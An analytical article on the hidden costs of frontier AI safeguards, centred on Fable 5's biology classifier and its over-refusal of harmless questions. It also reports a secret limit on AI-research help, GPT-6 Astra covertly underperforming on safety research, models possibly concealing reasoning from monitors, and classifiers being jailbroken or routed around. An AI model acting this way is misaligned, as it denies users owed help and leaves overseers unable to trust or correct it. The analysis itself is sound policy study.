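# Do frontier AI risk assessments count the harm done by their own safeguards?

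## What a frontier risk assessment is and what a safeguard can cost

In a frontier risk assessment, an AI company judges whether one of its most capable models could help someone cause a catastrophe, and whether it can release the model anyway. The answer usually depends on safeguards, which are measures meant to lower the risk from a model, such as training it to refuse certain requests, filtering its answers, watching how people use it or limiting who may use it. Safeguards also have drawbacks. In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic released a model called Claude Fable 5 with filters that blocked almost every question about biology, knowing that many of those questions were harmless. In an August post, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic said it did this because misuse in biology could be catastrophic and the broad block let people in other fields start using the model.

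A company can know about a harm like this, and publicly regret it, without weighing it when deciding whether to release a model. The stage at which the company might weigh it depends on how the assessment works.

### From threat model to release

Large developers publish frontier safety frameworks, which are policies for assessing and limiting severe risks from their most capable models. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of these developers, describes a common sequence of steps. The company works out who might do what with a model, tests whether the model could really help them, adds safeguards if it could, estimates the remaining risk, and decides how to proceed.

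A risk assessment starts with a threat model, which describes the likely attackers and the points at which an AI model could make their work easier. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) recommends writing an attack out as a sequence of steps and revising it regularly as attackers change their methods. In biology, Anthropic was worried about well-resourced attackers using Fable 5. It cited a US intelligence assessment that several states probably run offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes, and added that sophisticated actors know how to make a dangerous task look like ordinary research.

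Capability tests then show whether the model could give such people real help. Developers name the worrying abilities beforehand, as the Frontier Model Forum explains in its report on these tests. Each of these abilities is a capability threshold, such as the ability to help people with basic technical training make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. A company could instead base its threshold on the probability and severity of harm, the computing power used in training, or a particular outcome. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), capability is the usual choice in biology because it tracks risk better than computing power and is fairly simple to measure.

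In its launch announcement, Anthropic described a test involving adeno-associated viruses, which are simple viruses that doctors use to deliver gene therapies. The testers asked several AI models to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell, using unpublished candidates from the company Dyno Therapeutics. Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted, did better than specialised protein models, although Anthropic had not explicitly trained it for the task. This skill is dual-use, meaning that it could help people improve gene therapies but also design a dangerous virus. Based on all the evidence, Anthropic treated the model as able to help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. It judged that the model fell short of the threshold for novel ones, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for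 earlier models. Anthropic thought that without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

So Fable 5 needed safeguards. Some safeguards change the model itself, for instance by leaving dangerous material out of its training data. Others operate outside it, and the most important of these for Fable 5 were classifiers, which are smaller automated systems that scan requests or answers and flag those that appear dangerous. When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5, a less capable model answers instead, which is called a fallback.

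A classifier can miss a dangerous request (a false negative) or flag a request that the safeguard isn't meant to stop (a false positive). Reducing one kind of mistake tends to produce more of the other. Because dangerous requests are rare, even a very accurate classifier can flag mostly harmless ones. In an invented example, 100 requests in a million are dangerous. A classifier that catches 99 of them and wrongly flags only 1% of the rest will stop 99 dangerous requests and 9,999 harmless ones. Its recall (the share of dangerous requests it catches) is 99%, and its precision (the share of its flags that are right) is about 1%.

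Developers also accept some false positives on purpose. Anthropic gave its biology classifier a safety margin, which means it deliberately blocks a band of requests that are very likely benign. Anthropic chose a wider margin in cybersecurity for the later Fable 5.1 and said the classifiers would continue to block some benign uses.

The risk that remains after all this is the residual risk. Testers estimate it by attacking the safeguards. Outsiders in a bounty programme spent more than 1,000 hours on Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak, a general trick for getting past them, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief trial. Anthropic conceded that preventing such tricks completely is probably impossible, and aimed to make them slow and costly. Some developers have begun to turn such results into an explicit estimate. They compare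 the protected model with an unprotected one and ask experts how many attackers there are and how hard they would try.

In the final step, as the Frontier Model Forum describes it, the developer decides whether the safeguards work and whether the residual risk is acceptable. The Forum acknowledges the downsides of safeguards earlier, when developers choose among them, and it lists a classifier's precision among the things developers may test. But if two safeguards stop attackers equally well, and one blocks all of biology while the other blocks only the dangerous part, they leave the same residual risk. A company that looks only at residual risk has no reason to prefer the narrower one. Companies have discretion in this decision, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assessed twelve developers' policies, found the commitments in them too vague for anyone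 to predict company decisions with confidence.

### Who pays for a safeguard

Blocked help is the harm that users notice. For example, someone who asks what a laboratory result means may get a refusal, or a weaker answer from the fallback model. Declining, blocking or weakening help with harmless requests is called over-refusal. It affects patients, students, clinicians and anyone else whose innocent question resembles a dangerous one. Safeguards also affect all users slightly, because classifiers take computing time and can slow answers down.

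A count of false positives misses a different loss, the legitimate research that a safeguard blocks on purpose. After Anthropic narrowed the biology block in August, it still had Fable 5's classifiers stop work in virology, toxicology and molecular design because that work is dual-use. A classifier that blocks a virologist's legitimate project is therefore working as intended. Anthropic itself gave good reasons to think such work matters: makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to prevent, and the blood pressure drug captopril came out of research on toxic components of snake venom. The loss falls first on scientists, and later on patients if a treatment arrives late or never.

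When Anthropic launched Fable 5, its policy was to weaken the model's help with requests aimed at developing frontier language models, without telling the user. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage". Anthropic agreed to make the limits visible. Hiding a safeguard makes its harm very hard to count, because people who do not know that it has affected their work cannot complain about it.

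Storing traffic reduces privacy for everyone who uses the model, including people whose requests never trigger a classifier. Anthropic made storing all traffic for 30 days a condition of using Fable 5 and models of similar capability, including for business customers. It promised to use the data only for safety, log every time a person looks at it, and delete it after 30 days in almost all cases.

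Trusted access can restore some of the lost help by giving vetted users a model with looser safeguards. Anthropic planned to start its biology programme with a small number of researchers from life science organisations. This makes the burden unequal, because independent researchers, students and small laboratories with no well-known institution behind them seem likely to wait longest. Users who are admitted may have to give up some privacy to prove who they are.

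Anthropic released Fable 5 with a broad classifier to avoid a delay. The company estimated that waiting for more precise safeguards would have kept the model from users for weeks or months. The classifier avoided that wait but blocked questions from biologists, so the burden fell on them instead of on users generally.

A safeguard can also create a new danger that may harm the public at large. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can monitor that text for signs of harmful intent. The Frontier Model Forum warns that some training methods might push models to conceal their true reasoning, which would defeat the monitoring. Trusted access also creates a danger, because accounts with looser safeguards are worth stealing.

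### Countervailing risk

Regulators of food, water and cars faced this problem long before AI companies did. In *Risk vs. Risk*, Graham and Wiener (1995) gathered case studies, from battery recycling to hormone therapy, in which efforts to reduce one risk had increased another. In their terms, the target risk is the one a measure is meant to reduce, and a countervailing risk is a new harm that the measure creates. For example, they describe how a water authority might use less chlorine in drinking water because it has carcinogenic properties. But chlorine also kills microbes, so people who drink the water may then catch diseases that the chlorine used to prevent.

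Graham and Wiener sorted countervailing risks by whether the new harm is the same kind as the old one and whether it falls on the same people.

| | Same kind of harm | Different kind of harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Same people** | Risk offset | Risk substitution |
| **Different people** | Risk transfer | Risk transformation |

The chlorine case is a risk substitution because the same drinkers face a lower risk of cancer but a higher risk of infection. The Fable 5 block looks mostly like a risk transformation, since a biological attack threatens nearly everyone, while the block causes a different kind of harm to a much smaller group. But if the block slowed work on vaccines, part of its effect would come close to a risk offset, because it would add to the risk of disease while trying to reduce it.

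A trade-off of this kind need not be permanent, as Wiener (1998) showed with car airbags in *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management*. By the US road safety agency's count at the time, passenger-side airbags had saved 164 lives and killed 32 children. Weaker airbags would kill fewer children but save fewer adults, which would only shift harm from children to adults. A "smart" airbag that adjusts to the passenger could improve both outcomes, and Wiener called such a change "risk-superior". Developers have the same two options with classifiers. They can loosen a classifier, which lets through more harmless and more dangerous requests, or train one that tells them apart more accurately. Anthropic tried the second option in its August update by rewriting the classifier's rules, retraining the classifier, and checking that it still generally flagged harmful and dual-use requests.

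The legal scholars Rascoff and Revesz criticized the method in *The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis* (2002), objecting that people who look for a rule's bad side effects and ignore its good ones will always overstate the case against it. This applies to AI safeguards too. Stored conversations reduce users' privacy, but Anthropic also expects them to help it find and reduce false positives, and a fair account has to include that benefit. Wiener, in *Learning to Manage the Multirisk World* (2020), agrees that a full analysis covers both kinds of side effect, and maintains that the 1995 book already said so. In the earlier article, Wiener had also written that some of the familiar examples are probably exaggerated, and that risk regulation had almost surely done more good than harm overall.

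Wiener thinks the side effects of precautions need assessing even when the risk is a disaster that would end civilisation. Such risks still make the strongest case for precautions in advance, Wiener accepts, because nobody can learn from such a disaster by trial and error. There is also a simpler reason to assess side effects, even if a catastrophe would be far worse than a blocked question. Someone who puts preventing catastrophe above everything else must sometimes choose between two safeguards that prevent it about equally well, and can then decide only by their side effects.

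Graham and Wiener argued that capable people overlook side effects because their missions are narrow, their institutions are divided and their attention is limited, and because the people who suffer the side effects often have no voice in the decision. A threat model can have this last problem because it describes attackers in detail but doesn't require anyone to describe the student or the virologist whom the safeguard will stop.

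### Mentioned, measured, decisive

How fully an assessment accounts for harm of this kind depends on three things. The first is whether the company mentions the harm. The second is whether anyone measures how large it is and identifies who bears it. The third is whether it can change the decision, so that a large enough harm would lead the company to narrow the safeguard, choose another one or release the model on different terms.

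A company may publish a false-positive rate every month and never act on it, or it may act without measuring anything. An outcry after the release led Anthropic to change its hidden limits for AI research. "We made the wrong tradeoff," the company told WIRED, in a statement quoted by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*.

At launch, Anthropic acknowledged a downside to its biology block, writing that it had put a safe and early release first, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards". Its announcement reported that safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average, but that figure combines correct and mistaken flags and includes programmers who never ask about biology, so it is a poor measure of what biologists lost. Anthropic did weigh the blocked questions against weeks or months of delay, so the downside played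 some part in its decision. Neither the launch announcement nor the August post gives a level of blocking at which the company would have chosen differently.

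## Harmless requests that safeguards block

A classifier usually gives each request a score for how dangerous it looks, and the developer sets the threshold score at which the safeguard blocks a request. Lowering the threshold stops more dangerous requests but also more harmless ones. Until a more accurate classifier is ready, the developer can reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other.

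### Choosing a threshold

The rarer harmful requests are, the more harmless ones a classifier blocks for each harmful one it stops. Suppose a company receives a billion requests and one in a million is harmful. A classifier that catches 95% of those 1,000 harmful requests stops 950. If it also wrongly flags 0.1% of the almost one billion harmless requests, it blocks about a million of them, or about 1,050 for each harmful request it stops.

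In general, if *p* is the share of requests that are harmful, *r* the share of those that the classifier catches, and *f* the share of harmless requests that it wrongly flags, then:

harmless requests blocked per harmful one stopped = *f*(1 − *p*) / (*r* × *p*)

The tiny *p* in the denominator makes the result large. To block only one harmless request for each harmful one in this example, the classifier would have to wrongly flag fewer than one harmless request in a million.

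Whether it is worth blocking 1,050 harmless requests to stop one harmful one depends on how the two harms compare, and the average can mislead. Suppose the company could choose a looser threshold that catches 80% of the harmful requests and flags 0.02% of the harmless ones. It would stop 800 harmful requests and block about 200,000 harmless ones, or 250 for each harmful request stopped. The stricter threshold would stop 150 more harmful requests and block 800,000 more harmless ones, or over 5,300 for each. The company should judge the stricter threshold by that last figure, because it measures the effect of the extra strictness.

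The same reasoning can justify a deliberate safety margin. Blocking a request reduces expected harm if the odds that it is dangerous are greater than the harm of wrongly blocking it divided by the harm of wrongly allowing it. If wrongly allowing a request is a million times worse than wrongly blocking one, the company should block any request with odds above one in a million, including many that it is almost sure are harmless.

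A single miss may not help an attacker much. In its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which covers an earlier generation of models, Anthropic expected that attackers without expertise would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to make a weapon. If an attacker needs 24 answers and the classifier has an independent 50% chance of catching each request, the chance of getting all 24 on the first try is about one in 17 million. On this view, a mediocre classifier is enough, and a wide margin is hard to defend.

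An attacker who finds a universal jailbreak can reuse it, though, so the misses are not independent. Anthropic ran a public challenge in which people tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four got answers to all eight, and they needed 50 hours on average. Anthropic later deployed smaller classifiers with a lower target for false positives, and cautioned that these might be easier to beat than the ones in the challenge.

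### The Fable 5 biology block

Before Fable 5, Anthropic's classifiers blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. By the launch, Anthropic was no longer certain that this was enough, because models had become better at real scientific tasks and well-resourced attackers might want to use them. Such attackers may need only a few good answers, and the 2025 report had already described its safeguards as less effective against such threats. Anthropic therefore sent most biology and chemistry questions to Claude Opus 4.8, its next most capable model, instead of delaying the release.

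*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small pseudonymous test from June 2026, counted how many exam questions Fable 5's safeguards blocked. It used the first 15 questions in each of eight subjects from MMLU, a standard set of multiple-choice exam questions.

| Subject | Blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
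| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions in the same set-up, so the blocks came from Fable 5's safeguards. The overall block rate of 36% means little because it depends on which subjects the testers picked. With so few questions, the gap between high-school biology and virology could also be due to chance. But if the 15 high-school biology questions are typical, the classifier was very probably blocking more than three quarters of questions at that level.

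According to The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* (2026), the blocked questions became a running joke, and some users' sessions stopped mid-task.

The August revision took several weeks. Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules, which it calls a "constitution", to describe harmless uses in detail, and experts inside and outside the company commented on the changes. According to Anthropic, the retrained classifier was better at telling benign questions from dual-use ones, which let the company narrow the safety margin. If some dangerous requests look almost innocent, a few that the old margin would have stopped may now get through.

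The new classifier went live on August 6 in Anthropic's apps and on its developer platform. Customers who used Fable 5 through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait longer. People could now ask Fable 5 to explain a laboratory result or a symptom, and health professionals could get more help with clinical tasks. Requests that Anthropic considered dual-use still went to a weaker model, which by then was Opus 5.

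In August, Anthropic said that in its tests the update reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% across its products. A few weeks later, *Made with Fable 5.1*, the launch post for the next version, described the same improvement as an 85% drop in how often the safeguards fired on benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. The August figure is broader because it covers all biology fallbacks, including the ones Anthropic wanted. The effect on a user also depends on how often the old classifier blocked their questions. An 85% cut would leave 13.5% of them blocked if the old rate was 90%, but 6% if it was 40%.

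The launch post also reported that Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards produced 60% fewer false positives. Further down, Anthropic described this as about 60% fewer interventions per session for users of Claude Code, its programming tool. These are different claims, because interventions include correct ones. Part of the drop came from a rule change, since Anthropic now allowed people to use the model to find software vulnerabilities, though not to write attacks that exploit them. Security workers benefit from this change, but it would reduce interventions even if the classifier were no more accurate, so the 60% is a poor measure of how much the classifier improved. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, the safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5.

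### Measuring over-refusal

Researchers usually measure over-refusal as the share of harmless but dangerous-looking questions that a model refuses. XSTest, a 2023 test suite, includes questions such as how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a program. The later OR-Bench used language models to write such questions in large numbers. Both suites also include harmful questions, so that a model can't get a perfect score by answering everything.

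AI companies run similar tests and report them in system cards, the documents that describe a model's testing. In the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reported "very low rates of over-refusal" on topics covered by its usage policy, user wellbeing, and bias. Those tests concern how the model responds to sensitive topics, while a separate biology classifier keeps Fable 5 from answering some questions, including ones about giraffes. The Fable 5.1 card also says that the model rarely over-refused, but Anthropic ran that evaluation on Mythos 5.1, the version with looser safeguards. Both results greatly understate how often the public product would block a biology student's harmless questions.

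The cards also show that developers still struggle to reduce both kinds of mistake at once. Mythos 5.1 seldom refused harmless requests, but it gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did. On cybersecurity tasks in Claude Code, Sonnet 5, a less capable model, refused malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor but also refused more harmless ones.

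In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says that the model handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and makes fewer unnecessary refusals. But users are also affected by safeguards outside the model's own answers. Before the release, the technology site Notebookcheck reported that OpenAI had admitted Astra's safeguards would cause more friction at launch than the company wanted. When an action is flagged in ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex, the user has to review it before the work continues. In software that uses the model through OpenAI's programming interface (API), the task stops.

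Outside evaluators met the whole of Fable 5, classifiers included, when they tried to measure its abilities. Most test questions of this sort are harmless, so their logs show roughly how often the safeguards stopped ordinary work. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, collected the results from the first weeks after the launch:

- The testing firm Artificial Analysis saw Fable 5 fall back to Opus 4.8 on about 8% of the tasks in its main index, mostly on science questions.
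- On Agents' Last Exam, which consists of long tasks that a model carries out by itself, Fable 5 refused about 35%.
- Vals AI, another testing firm, reported that it refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

These rates differ mainly because the tests contain different amounts of science and security work. The type of question also matters, since the safeguards blocked none of the MMLU test's exam questions on computer security. No single over-refusal rate can describe a model like this, because a developer could accurately report 8% or nearly 100% depending on the questions it chose.

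### What an average rate hides

Anthropic's launch figure of under 5% of sessions did not show how much biologists lost, and Vals AI's results show how far an overall figure can understate the effect in one area. When Vals AI counted each refusal as a failure, Fable 5's overall score fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%. Its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, and its rank fell from second to 94th.

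A classifier can also hinder work that is close to a sensitive field but poses no obvious danger. Rob Patro maintains *salmon*, a program that biologists use to measure gene activity from sequencing data, and wanted to translate it into another programming language. Older Claude models had helped with similar translations without much trouble. When Fable 5 came out, Patro recounted in *Fable is not a useful model* (2026), the safeguards immediately flagged the detailed plan for the job and gave the option of sending it to Opus 4.8. Patro finished the new version anyway, but lost time and the help of a better assistant. One researcher's account can't establish how common such cases are, but it does show that biology safeguards can block people who aren't asking about biology.

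The same could happen to speakers of a language or dialect that a classifier's training data covers poorly. If they make up 1% of users and the classifier wrongly blocks 20% of their requests, those errors add only 0.2 percentage points to the overall rate. A developer would have to measure each group separately to notice.

Long tasks are more likely than short ones to be blocked by mistake. In its help article *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, Anthropic explains that the checks cover everything the model reads, including files, web search results and its memory of earlier conversations. A user can therefore trigger a block without typing anything suspicious. If each check has a 0.1% chance of a false positive and the checks are independent, a session with 500 checks has a 39% chance of at least one false positive. After a block switches the conversation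 to a weaker model, it stays there until the user switches back, and the original request may then trigger the safeguard again.

When a fallback model answers a blocked request, the user loses only the difference between the two models' answers, which is small on many questions. In Vals AI's test on GPQA Diamond, Fable 5 scored 93.18% with Opus 4.8 answering the questions it refused, and 55.56% without those answers. The fallback is on by default in Anthropic's apps, but programmers who use the API have to set it up themselves. People who use software built on the API may therefore get no answer to a harmless request if the developer hasn't set up the fallback.

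Users may also have to pay for harmless requests that safeguards block. Anthropic charges for some requests that its biology classifier blocks before the model has produced any answer, because free refusals would make it cheaper to probe the safeguards in a coordinated attack. Anthropic defends the charge by saying that, as of September 2026, biology was among the categories with its lowest false-positive rates. That is a striking change from June, but the classifier still blocks some harmless requests.

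A count of blocked requests gives an exam question about giraffes the same weight as a patient's question about a worrying laboratory result, even though the patient may not have a doctor to ask or may put off seeing one. A better measure would multiply the chance that the safeguard blocks each kind of request by what the person loses when it does. That is much harder to estimate than a block rate, because the developer would need to know what people did after the block.

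When a developer trains a skill out of a model, users get worse answers, and no classifier log records the loss. In November 2026, *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* (Pearl, 2026) reported complaints that Claude models were sabotaging machine learning research. One developer, Pietro Schirano, was so annoyed that he built a tool to pass Claude's work to other companies' models. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company did not weaken answers about AI research while the model was running, but that it had limited some of Fable 5.2's AI research skills in training. The complaints don't prove that this training caused the problems.

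### Safe completions

A developer can try to make each block less harmful instead of making fewer of them. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method that OpenAI used for GPT-5. Older models had learned either to answer a request fully or to refuse it, depending on what the user seemed to intend. The researchers asked one of those models, o3, for the same technical information about igniting fireworks by electricity in two different ways. It gave full instructions when the question read like an engineering exercise and refused when the wording sounded more suspicious. Under such a system, a person who writes bluntly or in a second language might get a refusal where a more polished writer gets an answer.

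Safe-completion training judges the answer instead of the person's apparent intent. The model first learns from examples to choose between a full answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that suggests alternatives. It then practises by reinforcement learning, which means that it tries out answers and receives a reward for each. Grading models score every answer from 0 to 1 for safety, *s*, and for helpfulness, *h*, and the reward is the product:

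*r* = *h* × *s*

In an invented example, a detailed and clearly dangerous answer to a dual-use question might have *h* = 1 and *s* = 0, so it earns nothing. A bare refusal is perfectly safe but nearly useless, and earns perhaps 0.1. A general explanation that leaves out the dangerous steps might have *h* = 0.6 and *s* = 1, and earns 0.6. The model therefore learns to give the general explanation. The formula is less strict about mild violations, since an answer with *h* = 1 and *s* = 0.7 would earn 0.7, more than the general explanation.

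To test safe completion, OpenAI trained two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training. An automated grader rated their answers to about 9,000 prompts on sensitive subjects from real ChatGPT use. The safe-completion version was safer on dual-use prompts and about equally safe on benign and malicious ones. Its safe answers were also more helpful, on a scale from 1 to 4. On a separate set of 620 prompts related to biological risk, it was as safe as the other version and about half a point more helpful.

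Human reviewers, who didn't see OpenAI's policies, mostly agreed. They compared answers to 2,000 prompts and rated 90% of the new version's answers safe, against 87% for the version trained to refuse. They found the new version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained version more helpful in 30%, with the rest ties. The differences between GPT-5 and o3 were somewhat larger, but those models differ in many other ways, so the smaller pair is better evidence for the method.

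The results are weaker evidence about over-refusal than they seem. The largest gain in helpfulness, more than one point, came on prompts that the grader had labelled malicious. Yuan and colleagues found significant but small gains on benign and dual-use prompts, which most wrongly refused people would be sending. The grader tended to label some arguably dual-use prompts as malicious, so part of the large gain may have gone to people with legitimate purposes. The helpfulness scores also leave out every answer that the grader judged unsafe. They give credit for warnings and alternatives, so an answer can score higher and still not tell people what they asked.

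For example, GPT-5 did not give the technical values requested in the fireworks question, even when the wording was innocent. Instead, it referred the user to safety standards and manufacturers' data, and offered to draft a checklist of questions for suppliers. This is more useful than a flat refusal, but o3 would have given the whole answer to a professional who asked in neutral terms. The new method leaves that professional worse off, which OpenAI accepts because the same details could help someone build a bomb.

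Safe-completion training also works only on requests that reach the model. When a separate classifier intercepts a request first, as on Fable 5, the model cannot give a careful partial answer. How much help the user gets then depends on the classifier's threshold and the quality of the fallback.

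## Legitimate research that safeguards exclude

A more accurate classifier helps people whom a safeguard blocks by mistake, but it does little for virologists and toxicologists because developers block much of that research on purpose. Even after the August update, Anthropic conceded that Fable 5 was not usable for professional biology research or drug development, because it still blocked virology, toxicology and molecular design.

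### Why a better classifier would not free this work

The drug captopril came from research on snake venom. Someone designing a medicine and someone designing a poison might ask, in exactly the same words, how the venom's toxic components act on the body. A classifier that sees only the text must give both requests the same score, so no threshold can allow the medical request and block the other.

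*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) places such requests in a grey zone, where the harm depends on who is asking and why. Vaccine researchers, for example, need to know which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. An attacker who wants a virus to escape the immune system could ask the same question, as one of a series of mundane technical questions that together replace a request the model would refuse. Users can explain why they want the answer, but attackers can make up an explanation, so a safeguard that relies on explanations is easy to fool.

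The developer therefore has to allow or block the whole category, unless it has information about the user from outside the conversation. In August 2026, Anthropic offered academic and nonprofit laboratories 10,000 free or discounted places on its Claude plans, but it still limited biologists and chemists to Opus-class models.

Nobody has measured how much those scientists lose, but Anthropic's reasons for the block suggest it could be a lot. Anthropic judged that Fable 5 could outperform experts on some very complex biological tasks, and that it could give a malicious user abilities available nowhere else. If so, an honest drug developer can't get those abilities elsewhere either. The stronger the case that a model would help an attacker, the more legitimate researchers in the same field are likely to lose without it.

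### The hidden limit on AI research

Biologists could see when Fable 5 passed their question to another model, but Anthropic hid the limit on help with frontier AI development, so people who build AI models could not tell when it applied to them. The limit covered work such as building the infrastructure for training a large model. Within hours of the launch on June 9, 2026, critics were circulating the paragraph of the 319-page system card that disclosed it. According to Goldman, Anthropic estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic and defended it as a way to avoid helping the actors most willing to break its terms.

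Some critics objected to the secrecy. Users normally learn something from a poor answer about the model's limits or about the question, but users of Fable 5 could no longer tell a real limit from an imposed one. The uncertainty could affect many more people than the 0.03%, because anyone working on AI might wonder whether an answer had been weakened. The open-model researcher Nathan Lambert called the policy "anti-science".

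Others objected to the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier AI research while hindering everyone else, which would concentrate power without stopping the frontier from advancing. Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser, thought the policy strengthened the suspicion that companies use safety to justify monopoly. Behnam Neyshabur, who once co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, worried about medical research that depends on developing new AI methods. Neyshabur did not show that the safeguard had affected any such project, which would have been difficult because the safeguard was hidden.

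Anthropic ended the secrecy about a day after the launch but kept the restriction. Flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and programmers using the API would receive a reason for each refusal. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals.

Anthropic had hidden the safeguard because people who can see that they have been blocked can reword the request until it gets through. A visible safeguard has to withstand this probing, which takes time to get right. Hiding the safeguard gives attackers less to learn from, so the developer can target it more narrowly and wrongly flag very few people. After the reversal, Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

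The trade-off is real, but secrecy was probably least effective against the people it was aimed at. Anthropic had described the policy in a public document, and a well-funded AI laboratory could compare Fable 5's answers with another model's or run the code. An independent researcher with less money and time would be more likely to accept a weak answer. Outside evaluators could also have mistaken a weakness Anthropic had imposed for a lack of ability, and underestimated the model.

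A model can also do poor research even when no policy requires it to. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had covertly underperformed on some safety research.

### The blocked biology accounts

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) includes five case studies of scientists who used Claude for work that could support biological weapons, the kind of biology Anthropic's safeguards are meant to stop. Anthropic banned the accounts. It also searched 30 days of activity associated with what it called adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and only some had notable dual-use potential.

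| Research | Possible benefit | What Claude did |
|---|---|---|
| Mutations that help chikungunya virus spread and evade immunity | Vaccines and treatments | The classifier blocked help with a grant application; Claude later edited related research documents |
| Adaptation of bird flu to mammals | Earlier warning of dangerous natural strains | Anthropic's weakest models helped with planning, data analysis and writing |
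| Orthopoxvirus genes that disable immune defences | Weakened, safer viruses | Opus 5 drafted an entire grant application in about an hour |
| Toxic peptides from animal venoms | Painkillers and antidepressants | Claude helped build a catalogue and a system for designing new molecules |
| Redesigned toxins | Mostly medical uses | Claude helped with several design projects and with progress reports |

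Anthropic did not establish that any of these people meant harm. It wrote of the scientists, "We do not assert that they intended harm." It withheld their names, institutions and countries because identifying them could endanger them.

The venom project closely resembles the work that led to captopril. Its stated aim was to find medicines, but its catalogue included molecules suited to paralysing people as well as to relieving pain. Neither this project nor the toxin project involved Fable 5, and the classifier let most of both through because Anthropic had designed it mainly to keep novices from making known weapons. A classifier broad enough to stop both projects would also stop many people looking for medicines like captopril. Anthropic has accepted that consequence on Fable 5 by blocking toxicology and molecular design.

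Companies have good reason to act before anyone can prove intent. Skilled attackers can make their work look beneficial, so a company that waits for someone to state a harmful purpose will mostly catch careless people. Sometimes even the researchers don't know the purpose. Most of the thousands of scientists at Biopreparat, a Soviet weapons programme, thought they were doing basic or defensive research.

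Some projects are dangerous even if everyone involved means well, because a laboratory accident could be catastrophic. The bird flu researcher planned to introduce mutations associated with adaptation to mammals and with airborne spread, and the researcher's group probably had the virus in its laboratory. Related viruses have killed roughly half of the people with confirmed infections, and humans have almost no immunity to them.

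But the evidence against these scientists is weaker than the descriptions suggest. In all five cases, people got around Anthropic's regional restrictions, and some used disguised accounts. Anthropic treats this partly as a sign that they knew their work was sensitive. Yet anyone in an unsupported country has to hide their location to use Claude for any purpose. If weapons scientists and ordinary scientists there are equally likely to hide it, then hiding it doesn't help Anthropic distinguish between them. The toxin researcher's instruction to keep the substances vague in official progress reports is more suspicious, although scientists also keep unpublished work vague to protect it from rivals.

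Outsiders can't check Anthropic's judgement either, because it withheld the names of the scientists, biological agents and techniques. This protects the scientists and avoids spreading dangerous information, but nobody else can tell how many virologists would consider the work routine.

The bans had mixed results. The chikungunya request came through a platform that served dozens of life scientists and hid their locations. Anthropic banned its accounts in May, but the operator was back within days. The developer then changed the platform to send sensitive biology questions to more permissive models. Claude wrote most of the code for this change after the developer presented the task as a way to reduce over-refusal. Classifiers blocked the bird flu researcher from doing such work on the stronger models. That left Claude Sonnet 4 and later Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic judged to have given mostly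 clerical help.

The five cases give Anthropic good reason to find out who is doing sensitive work and where, because the content alone didn't show whether the work was dangerous. They don't support banning whole fields. Anthropic similarly concluded that trusted access is the only safe way to offer frontier abilities in biology.

### How trusted access works

Wybitul describes how such a system might work. The developer defines risky categories, such as advanced virology, and publishes the credentials that each one requires. While the model writes an answer, a classifier checks whether it falls into one of these categories. If it does, the system looks up the user's credentials and either lets the model continue or stops it and tells the user what verification is missing. Clearly harmful requests remain blocked for everyone. In Wybitul's first version, researchers would prove their affiliation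 by providing a work email address and confirmation from an authorised person at their institution, and an outside company would verify this evidence.

For an earlier generation of models, Anthropic exempted some users from its classifiers after staff checked whether their organisation was legitimate and complied with company policies, and how well it protected information. The newer Life Sciences Verification Program is open to life science professionals. According to Anthropic, they get Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that are more permissive for biology, so some safeguards still apply.

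OpenAI's arrangement for biology, the *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, seems more selective. It is for chosen institutions that already have service agreements with the company. Before giving them less restricted services, OpenAI considers signs of good governance and safety, including biosafety and security controls. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work.

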